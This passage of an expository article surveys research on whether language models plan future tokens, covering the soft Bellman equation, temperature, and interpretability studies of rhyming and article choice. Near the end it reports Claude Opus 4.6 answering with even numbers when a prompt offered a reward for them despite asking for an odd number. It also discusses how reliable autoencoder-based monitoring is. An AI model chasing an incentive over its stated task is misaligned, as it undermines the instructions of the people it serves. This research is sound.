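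The formula for V(s) sums over only the next token, but each q in it includes the next V, and so on to the end of the text. Expanded, V(s) is the logarithm of a sum over all complete continuations, where each continuation adds the exponential of its total reward.

In reinforcement learning, which trains systems to earn rewards, this is called the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation bases a situation's value on the best possible continuation, while the soft version includes every continuation and gives better ones more weight. The general form also averages over uncertain outcomes and discounts later rewards. Text needs no average, because choosing a token always has the same result: the token is added to the context. Blondel and colleagues also apply no discount.

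Suppose that in a two-step story, Mara steals a spoon or a rope, then leaves by the window or the roof. Spoons are more common at supper, so exp(r) is 3 for "spoon" and 1 for "rope". Climbing down from the roof on a rope makes by far the best ending, so exp(r) is 9 for "roof" after "rope" and 1 for every other exit. The weight of each complete story is the product of its two exp(r) values.

| Story | Weight | Probability |
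|---|---|---|
| spoon, window | 3 × 1 = 3 | 18.75% |
| spoon, roof | 3 × 1 = 3 | 18.75% |
| rope, window | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6.25% |
| rope, roof | 1 × 9 = 9 | 56.25% |

To get the next-token scores, we work backwards. After "spoon", the two exits have weights of 1 and 1, so V = log 2 ≈ 0.69. After "rope", they have weights of 1 and 9, so V = log 10 ≈ 2.30. The total scores at supper are therefore:

q(spoon) = log 3 + log 2 ≈ 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79

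q(rope) = log 1 + log 10 ≈ 0 + 2.30 = 2.30

Softmax turns these into probabilities of 6/16 for "spoon" and 10/16 for "rope". On immediate reward alone, "spoon" would have a probability of 75%, but the value term lowers it to 37.5%. If the program draws "rope", it then draws "roof" with a probability of 9/10, so the probability of drawing "rope" and then "roof" is 10/16 × 9/10 = 9/16, or 56.25%, as in the table. The program draws the two words separately, but the probabilities for the first draw already account for "roof".

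The equation alone doesn't establish that every language model weighs up the future. *From r to Q* (2024) had already pointed out that a language model's scores always solve this equation for some reward, which would be true even of a model that writes gibberish. The model's probabilities determine how whole texts compare with one another, but not how much of any token's score is reward and how much is value, the part that counts as looking ahead. For example, if we take the logarithms of the probabilities as the scores, V is zero everywhere, and the reward for "rope" already includes the benefit of the good ending.

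We learn more from the equation if we start with what makes a complete text good or likely and ask whether next-token prediction can capture it. Blondel and colleagues prove that training on next tokens and training on complete texts have the same optimum, as long as the model can assign any score to any token in any context. Both kinds of training also reached the same minimum error when they trained tiny models on artificial data, with few enough possible texts to calculate everything exactly. They present this as a reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who argued in 2024 that next-token training is inherently short-sighted. According to Blondel and colleagues, the training objective is sound, and models fail to plan because its optimum is hard to reach.

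### The cost of looking ahead

That difficulty can be enormous, because calculating V directly means summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens, so a network has to approximate the sum without listing its terms. Blondel and colleagues describe q as having a dual task, because each score has to reflect both the token's own merit and the value of everything that might follow. The network has to compute these scores from the preceding text alone. They cite a theorem that some sufficiently large network can approximate the exact scores as closely as we like, but this doesn't mean that training will find that network. Any errors in the scores also weaken the guarantee, because the bound on the mismatch between the two distributions grows in proportion to the length of the text.

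For some texts, there is probably no efficient way to compute the next token from the text so far. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a text that consists of a number followed by its prime factors. A program with private memory can write one easily. It picks two primes, say 89 and 97, multiplies them, writes 8633, and then writes the primes it remembered. A model that has only the text must write 8633 first and then factor it. This is easy for four digits, but there is no known efficient method for ordinary computers when the number has many hundreds of digits. The chain rule still holds, and the correct factors have a probability of 1 once the number is on the page, but nobody knows how to compute that probability in a reasonable time.

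Arnon and colleagues also calculate that a sampler with no memory beyond the text can closely imitate one that stores k bits of private information, but it may have to be about 2ᵏ times as large, with some further overhead. Roughly speaking, it has to account for every possible value of that information. If Mara has privately chosen one of eight escape routes, the choice takes 3 bits and the factor is only 8. For 100 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰. So a model can often do without a stored intention when there are few possible intentions and the text gives good evidence about them.

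The order of writing matters too. Arnon and colleagues show that a sampler that can insert tokens anywhere can easily write the factoring text, because it can write the primes first and then insert their product before them. Written reasoning helps in a similar way, since a model can choose the primes there before it writes its answer. A detective story has the same structure when the clues come before the solution. Choosing a murderer and then inventing clues is much easier than writing intricate clues and then working out who they point to.

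### How a draw commits the text to a plan

When a context is compatible with several plans, the next-token probabilities are a blend of what each plan would predict. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, describe generated text in this way, as a mixture of groups such as stories about cats and stories about dogs. For two plans, A and B, the probability of the next token y is:

p(y | s) = P(A | s) p_A(y | s) + P(B | s) p_B(y | s)

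P(A | s) is the probability that the text so far, s, belongs to a story with plan A, and p_A(y | s) is the probability that the next token in such a story is y. Each new token changes P(A | s) and P(B | s) because it fits one plan better than the other.

Suppose Mara is equally likely to be sneaking past the guard or bribing him. At certain points in the story, the next word has a 0.3 probability of being "quietly" if she is sneaking and 0.1 if she is bribing. At the first of these points, the probability averaged over the two plans is 0.2. If the program draws "quietly", the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of sneaking, since the word is three times as likely under that plan. Each further "quietly" at these points triples the odds.

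| Times the program has drawn "quietly" | Odds of sneaking | Probability of sneaking | Probability of "quietly" next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 28% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 29.3% |

After three such words, the story is almost certainly about sneaking, and the model's probabilities for all later words shift accordingly. A mention of the guard snoring becomes more likely, and a mention of the coins in Mara's shoe becomes less likely. The three draws together selected a plan, although no single draw did, and later steps follow it.

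On average, the draws leave the two plans equally likely. If the first draw produces a word other than "quietly", the odds of sneaking shift slightly down, to 7 to 9, or a probability of 43.75%. This happens 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, the draw produces "quietly" and the probability of sneaking rises to 75%. The weighted average is exactly 50%. Across many stories, Mara sneaks out in half and bribes the guard in half, but a single story will usually settle on one of the two. The network doesn't need to contain a list of plans, because anything that computes the exact blended probabilities will behave the same way.

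How soon the text settles on one plan depends on how different the plans look. Li and colleagues give an example in which each step of a text goes up or down, and two modes of writing differ only in how often they go up. If the probability of an upward step is 0.5 + Δ in one mode and 0.5 − Δ in the other, the mode becomes clear over a number of steps proportional to 1/Δ². Halving Δ makes this stretch four times as long, but the total length of the text has no effect on it. Plans can also look identical for a long time and then diverge at a single word.

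Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such words in the output of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. For each question, they took one answer and had the model write many continuations from each point in it, including from likely tokens that it hadn't used. In one answer, most continuations from before the 34th token ended with the correct name, Robin Tunney, but most from that token on ended with a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some of the decisive tokens were names or dates, but others were spaces or punctuation marks. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that unexpected forks of this kind could mean that the model was deciding the outcome as it sampled, rather than planning its answer beforehand. This is what we would expect if sampling a token can commit the model to a plan, and the example shows that the model can become committed to a mistake just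 as firmly.

A model treats a word it has drawn as evidence about the rest of the text, and whether this is reasonable depends on what the word is about. In a story, the drawn word helps to make Mara a sneak, so there is nothing for the model to get wrong. But a word drawn to state a fact about the world can be false. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the name was good evidence. The model's own guess isn't evidence, but once "Maxwell" is in the context, the model may continue as if it were true.

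*Shaking the foundations* (2021) had already analysed this error. It proposes treating the tokens a model generates as interventions, which can change what happens next but give no evidence about hidden facts that were already settled. A plan involves both future actions and such facts. A sampled word can settle that an assistant will repair a program by rewriting a certain function, but it has no effect on whether the fault is in that function.

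### Temperature for tokens and for whole texts

Drawing tokens one at a time is equivalent to drawing complete texts only when the temperature is 1. People often lower the temperature to get more probable output. Programs normally do this by making likely tokens more likely at each step. Karan and Du call it a common misconception that this is the same as making likely complete texts more likely.

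Suppose a text can begin with opening A, with probability 0.6, or opening B, with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete text that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. B has only one continuation, so its complete text has a probability of 0.4.

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them to add up to 1. If we apply it to each token, the openings have weights of 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16, so A is chosen 69% of the time. If we apply it to complete texts, the ten texts that start with A have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, against 0.16 for B, so A is chosen only 18% of the time. The two methods also give different results at every other temperature except 1.

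| Temperature | Chance of A, applied per token | Chance of A, applied to whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 79% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.5% |

The two methods differ by one factor. For a token y in context s, the weights before rescaling are:

per token: p(y | s)^(1/τ)

whole text: p(y | s)^(1/τ) × Σ_c p(c | s, y)^(1/τ)

where c runs over all the complete continuations after y. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes the extra factor as a correction that takes the future into account. It equals 1 at the last token, where nothing is left to continue. In the example it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A and 1 for B. At temperatures below 1, it favours tokens whose continuations are concentrated on a few possibilities, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also finds.

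In the Bellman equation, the score q includes a value term that sums over continuations at temperature 1. The program divides all of q by the temperature, including this term. But lowering the temperature also changes how likely those continuations are, so the value term should be recomputed at the new temperature, and per-token temperature only rescales the old value.

This affects plans because an opening may be probable only because it could continue in many ways. "Mara looked around the room" fits almost any story, while "Mara had counted the guard's steps for nine nights" fits only a few. A low per-token temperature can therefore favour a vague opening over a definite one, even if the definite opening leads to the most likely story. Greedy decoding has the strongest bias of this kind. In the example, it picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.06, although one with a probability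 of 0.4 was available. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the most likely complete text can be hard even when every next-token probability is easy to compute, so no general remedy takes little computation.

Karan and Du built a program that approximates whole-text temperature. It writes a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, and writes a new version from there. It then keeps one of the two versions, favoring the one that is more probable as a whole. Unlike the ordinary generation loop, it can replace a bad word after generating the text that follows. On small models without further training, it roughly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and did better on some programming tasks. But probable text isn't always good, and *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines how this kind of sampling can fail.

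### When the texts contain no good plan

Exact sampling reproduces whatever the modelled texts contain. If half of them stray from the plan, half of the samples will too. Asking for a successful outcome doesn't fully solve this, because the probability of each step then depends on how the writers or players in the training data would have continued after it.

Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. A heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses.

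Now suppose a perfect predictor is trained on players who choose at random, and has to continue games that end in a win. A random player starts with a diamond and wins in 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of games, and starts with a heart and wins in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of games. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so the predictor will play a heart first two thirds of the time. But if it starts with a diamond, it will always play the other two diamonds, since every winner who started that way did so. The predictor usually doesn't choose the best plan because its probabilities for the first move are based on a random player making the later moves, when the predictor will actually make them. Those probabilities are exactly right for the games it learned from, so a larger model trained on the same games would have the same problem.

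Training the predictor again on its own games corrects this step by step. In the first set of games, it opens with a diamond 1/3 of the time and always wins. It opens with a heart 2/3 of the time and wins half of those games, which is also 1/3 of the total. Since each opening produces the same number of wins, the next predictor opens with a diamond half the time. The one after that does so two thirds of the time, and the odds of a diamond opening keep doubling with each round. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, and it also helped in their experiments with small models on simple games. They point out that the later training stages of assistants similarly train models on their own outputs. An assistant trained this way can learn to start a long repair that few people in its original training data would have finished, because it has learned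 from its own attempts that it will finish.

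## Evidence that models represent later words and write towards them

When Mara takes a rope at supper because escaping over the roof makes the best ending, the probability of "rope" already reflects "roof", a word the model hasn't written yet. The equations don't specify how the network computes that probability. It could represent "roof" in its activations and favour "rope" for that reason, or it could have learned that ropes are common in escape stories and represent nothing about the ending. To tell these apart, researchers look for representations of later words in the activations and change them before the model writes those words.

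Many of the experiments use rhyming couplets, because the position and rough sound of the rhyming word are easy to predict. In the best-known example, the prompt asks for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing such a line. A model that improvises writes one word after another and selects a rhyme only at the end, while a model that plans represents "rabbit" from the start and writes a line that can end with it.

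### Why reading a later word is not enough

Suppose a probe, a small model trained to read information from activations, finds "rabbit" at the line break, before the language model has written the second line. This shows that the ending is predictable from the activations, but the language model may not be planning it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen) illustrates this point with a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

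A probe can read information that the network never uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, explain how this could happen in a couplet. If attention copies the sound of "grab it" to the line break, a probe there can predict the likely rhyme, even if no later computation reads the copy. The probe may also compute some of the information itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses this problem for signals about possible futures. Such a signal may come from a computation in the model, but a decoder may also have learned to reconstruct it from other information.

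Researchers can test whether a representation affects the output by steering, which means changing activations during generation. If they suppress the representation of "rabbit" at the line break and the line then ends with another word, the representation was helping to produce the ending. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning.

Their test also requires backward planning, in which the representation of the later word shapes the words before it. Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This is only forward planning, because the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was. In the couplet, "rabbit" could have shaped the words "like a starving", which suit a rabbit better than most other endings.

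### Rabbit and habit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to break the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept, and traced which features led to "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

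When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The evidence for backward planning is that the words leading up to the ending changed along with it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had also raised the probability of "like", which introduces the comparison with an animal. Without those features, the comparison disappeared.

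The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line no longer rhymes, but it makes sense as a line about a meadow, with "verdant" leading into "green". If the injection had only changed the last word, the line would probably still have been about the night.

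In the carrot couplet, steering towards "green" affected the last word when the researchers did it at the line break, but not at any other token they tried. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) say in *What's the Plan?* that outsiders can't reproduce the study because the model is closed and the method is complex and expensive.

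Haiku also had two endings available at the line break, so its plan was not a single fixed choice. The words it wrote next could still favour one of them, as "His hunger was like a" fits "rabbit" much better than "habit".

### Editing a description in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the carrot experiment on a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into English and back again. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations from one position and describes them in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to recover the original activations. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error:

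error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the list of activations, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. Untrained copies write nonsense when given activations, so the researchers first train them on summaries of ordinary text. After the full training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

At the line break in the carrot couplet, the description kept returning to a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction, Δ, from the rabbit plan to the mouse plan. They then added this direction to the model's activations at the line break:

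h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the edit relative to the original activations. In one sample with the edit, Opus wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Once α was large enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. Neither rhymes with "grab it", so the edit was strong enough to override the rhyme.

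Steering succeeded in only about half of the samples, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the activations with the reconstruction of the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they did it at the layer where the earlier study had found the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may have more effect at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too rough.

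The result supports forward planning but is weaker evidence for backward planning. "His hunger was like a" suits a mouse as well as a rabbit, so the model hardly had to change the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that adding "mouse" to the activations might make the word more likely in general, without replacing a plan.

### Invented explanations

The descriptions are not reliable evidence of a plan. The one for the carrot couplet referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more often right than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could only check claims about the text, and there is no similar way to check a claim that the model expects to write "rabbit".

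Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training has the wrong target for this purpose. A description succeeds if it lets the reconstructor identify the right activations, even if it is wrong about what they do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a closely related method in which the explanations identified the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

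In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims in explanations of the open model Qwen3-8B. In a short final stage of training, they used another language model to reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. Applying such supervision throughout training also reduced false claims, but apparently by making the explanations vaguer.

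Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the explanations reveal why a model gave an answer. They marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and looked for cases in which the mark had caused the model's mistake. The explanations gave some indication of this early in training, but neither further training nor any change to the method improved it. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. The claim that Opus wrote "like" because "rabbit" was coming depends on such information, since it implies that the line would otherwise have been different. An explanation can suggest such a plan, but researchers have to change the activations to test it.

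### "An" before "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler case than rhyme, because the deciding word usually comes straight afterwards. Suppose that "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "accountant" 60% of the time, "auditor" 10% and "bookkeeper" 30%, always with an article and no adjective. The correct probability of "an" is then the total for the nouns that start with a vowel sound:

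P(an) = P(accountant) + P(auditor) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

If the program draws "a", it can no longer write "accountant", and the next draw will give "bookkeeper". The model can therefore predict a noun that is never written, and a random draw may rule out even the most likely one.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice between "a" and "an" in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Models with up to 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-weight models sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the 14-billion-weight model did so in over 80% of the cases that called for it. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and raised the probability of "an". Removing them made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying these features by five greatly raised the probability of "an", including in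 the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. The same changes had almost no effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

Another of their tasks makes it less plausible that the model simply treats "an accountant" as a single expression several tokens long. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. Smaller models could work out that one dog was left, but still wrote that there "are 1 dog". The largest model used the answer when choosing the verb, and "is 1" isn't a stock phrase.

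Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found a similar process in three models with only 1 to 3 billion weights. They first looked for a direction in the models' representations that separates words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound. They trained a classifier on ordinary words such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It sorted almost all of these correctly, so the direction reflects sound rather than spelling.

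Next, they used the activations at the point where the model chooses the article to predict the activations at the next position. In late layers, the noun was among the five most likely words in this prediction about 90% of the time. They then changed only the part of the activations that corresponds to the predicted noun's first sound. At the most effective layer of each model, this switched the article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases.

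Kim and Lee found that models this small forecast the noun, but the smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study never chose "an". The difference is probably due in part to how each study selected its examples. Kim and Lee used sentences from Wikipedia and kept only those in which the model's top choices matched both the article and the word after it. Their results describe what happens when a model gets the article right, whereas Hanna and Ameisen also measured how often it does.

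### Couplets in open models

Maar and colleagues studied couplets in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over many first lines. They subtracted one family's average from another's to get a direction from the first rhyme to the second, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. This made the models write the new rhyme about as often as they normally wrote the correct one, except for the models that were worst at rhyming.

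They also tested for backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to fit a planned ending. Given the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards "-ain", it tended to write "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what remained. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match, so if "enduring sun and" still leads to "rain", the words before it must have prepared for that ending. In all the models, these shortened lines led to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

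Hanna and Ameisen came to a more negative conclusion about Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they reduced the features for the original rhyme and added amplified features for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest rhymed around 60% of the time without steering. This is forward planning, and the words before the rhyme changed too. To test whether those words had been written for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, then had the model complete each while still steering it. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the changed words had not made that rhyme more likely.

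Tracing the features showed that the model usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, it attended to the last word of the first line, retrieved its sound, and picked a rhyme. But in a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Steering with such features in prose sometimes produced a whole phrase that led up to the word, so the models may plan a short phrase ahead even if they do not plan the whole line.

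Ma and Rui asked where the information about the rhyme is when the model uses it. They ran a model on two first lines that differed only in the last word, for example "fright" and "fear". During the "fright" run, they replaced the activations at one token with those from the "fear" run, a method known as patching. If the model then rhymed with "fear", the activations at that token were carrying the rhyme. The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers at the last word or at the line break. Size is the number of weights in billions (B).

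| Model | Patched at last word | Patched at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3 27B was the only one of 14 models in which patching the line break had a clear effect. When Ma and Rui patched the model one layer at a time, the last word of the first line mattered in the early layers, and the line break took over at around layer 30 of 62, with a peak of 63%. Five attention heads, the parallel lookups within a layer, moved most of the information from the last word to the line break. The other models kept using the last word for the rhyme. Probes could still find the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but patching there had almost no effect, so these models did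 not rely on that information.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a specific later word and suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later word. No feature met these criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the model seems to have improvised the line.

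The same model did meet the researchers' criteria for planning in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. While the model was choosing the comma after "sorted(marks", a feature already favoured the "1" that would come several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket and never specified which element to sort by, so the program failed its test. In other tasks the model improvised, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

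### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Steer towards another rhyme or answer | Planning in every model, weaker in small ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Change features for words and rhyme sounds | Plans for "an"; little backward planning in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Patch the last word or the line break | Line break matters only in Gemma-3 27B |
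| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppress features for a specific later word | Improvises the couplet; plans in some code |

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Steering at the last word of the first line is similar to changing "brick" to "pain" in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should respond, including one that doesn't use the first line's rhyme until it reaches the end of the next line. So a change in the final rhyme shows that the model uses the last word, but not that it selected an ending in advance. When Maar and colleagues steered at the line break instead, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Their result agrees with Ma and Rui's for the one model that both studies single out.

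The line break is also an imperfect test. A model could write towards a rhyme without storing anything there if it looked back at "brick" before every word and worked out again which endings were likely. As with Mara's intention, a plan can persist because the model recomputes it from the same text. Conversely, an effect at the line break may only mean that the model has copied a sound there, not that it has picked a word. The Haiku study provides more specific evidence because it found features for the words "rabbit" and "habit".

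The tests of backward planning also differ in what could lead the model to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words in between could do so. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line. The steering alone could produce the rhyme, which would make a modest amount of preparation hard to detect. This may explain part of the gap between the two teams' results. However, Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the steered words help more than the original ones, whereas a result above chance may reflect only a few lines with obvious endings.

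The studies also disagree partly because they define planning differently. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as encoding properties of later words, so a representation of a rhyme family is enough. Nainani and colleagues require a feature that points to a particular word, so a model that represented only the sound "-abit" would not qualify. Their method can also miss a plan that no single feature captures, and a negative result on one couplet can't rule out planning in others. Even in the Haiku model, evidence of planning appeared in only about half of the poems.

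Within most model families, larger models rhyme better and show more signs of planning. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, though, since Llama-3 70B made no use of the line break while the smaller Gemma 2 9B did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning most improves their predictions. Agreement between an article and a noun is very common in training text and couplets are rare, which would explain how the same model can prepare for "accountant" but write a poem without planning its rhymes.

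### A later word and a character's aim

There is good evidence that models plan one or a few tokens ahead. Several methods, applied to different models, show that a representation of a coming word affects the choice of an article, a verb or a piece of code before it. The evidence for planning across a line of verse, about eight tokens in Ma and Rui's couplets, is strong for some models and mixed for others. These results show that a model can have information about its next words when it writes the present one.

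Mara's wish to leave the house differs from a planned "rabbit". The couplet ends when the model writes that word, and the first line limits the choice to a few candidates. Mara's aim doesn't correspond to any particular word. It has to influence what she takes at supper, what she says to the guard and what she does when she finds bars on the window, and it may have to persist even if every step she planned fails. A feature for "window" could make the model mention a window several words later without representing why she wants to reach it.

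To find an aim in the activations, researchers would need to change something more general than a word and see whether the model acted differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came somewhat closer to this in another experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number but included a line in the prompt offering a reward for even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then edited the description of its activations at the end of that line, changing "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not insert a number for it to repeat. This suggests that the activations represented the incentive and that this influenced the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and the output was a single number, so the model did not have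 to pursue the reward over several steps.

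## How far ahead unwritten planning reaches

In the couplets, the planned word was about eight tokens away, but Mara's escape may take several pages. How much of the escape the activations could plan depends on three quantities. Distance is the number of tokens between the activations and the text they contain information about. Detail is how specific that information is. For example, the activations at supper might indicate that Mara gets away, but not how. Depth is the number of steps one forward pass can work out when each depends on the one before. To choose the spoon for a good reason, the network might have to work out that a spoon can lift the latch, that lifting the latch opens the window, and that the window leads to the yard.

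A model can be good at predicting far ahead but bad at working through many dependent steps without writing them down, or the reverse. Predicting that an essay question will get a long answer requires very few dependent steps, though it concerns text far ahead. Answering a logic puzzle in one word may require many, even though the answer is the very next token.

### Reading a whole response from the prompt

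Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested how much they could learn about a whole response before the model wrote any of it. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, had the model respond with greedy decoding, and trained small probes to predict six properties of the response from those activations. The two structural properties were the response's length in tokens and the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem. The two content properties were which animal the model would introduce into a story and which option it would choose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasons. The last two were whether an answer would be correct and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the truth.

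For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an assistant model with 7 billion weights, the predicted and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.85. A correlation of 1 would mean that the probe put all the responses in the right order, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation fell to 0.64 when Dong and colleagues tested the probe on prompts from a different dataset. For the number of steps, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.66. Probes on the version of the model without assistant training did about as well on steps but worse on length, at 0.57 and 0.30. Probes for the other four properties also beat random guessing, and within each model family, responses from larger models were easier to predict.

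The probes predict far ahead, since a response can run to hundreds of tokens, but it is less clear that they found plans. With greedy decoding, the prompt and the weights determine every word of the response, so all six properties can in principle be predicted from the prompt. Small probes succeed, which shows that the information is easy to read, but much of it may only describe the request. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for the capital of France, and a story that opens in the woods is more likely to feature a squirrel than an octopus. A probe could use such cues even if the model had not chosen anything in advance. Dong and colleagues did not change the activations, and they leave open whether this information influences the response.

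They also asked models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. Estimates from models without assistant training barely correlated with the actual lengths, and most assistants did only slightly better, so a probe could read information that the models could not report.

Dong and colleagues tracked how well their probes predicted the choice of animal and the correctness of answers over the course of the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models begin with an outline, then concentrate on local wording, and return to the outline as the answer approaches. But they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have dipped partly because the model stores the same information differently once it is writing.

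### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for more detail over a shorter distance. They had Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion weights, write texts of several paragraphs, and recorded its activations at the break before each new paragraph. They tried to recover the coming paragraph from those activations in two ways. First, they copied the activations into an otherwise blank context and let the model continue from there. Second, they trained a linear map from the activations to a list of numbers that a separate program could turn into text.

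The table compares both methods with having the model write the paragraph again from the full text. A program scored similarity by comparing the meanings of the texts. Another language model judged whether the two paragraphs had at least related subjects and whether they shared details, including some supporting facts.

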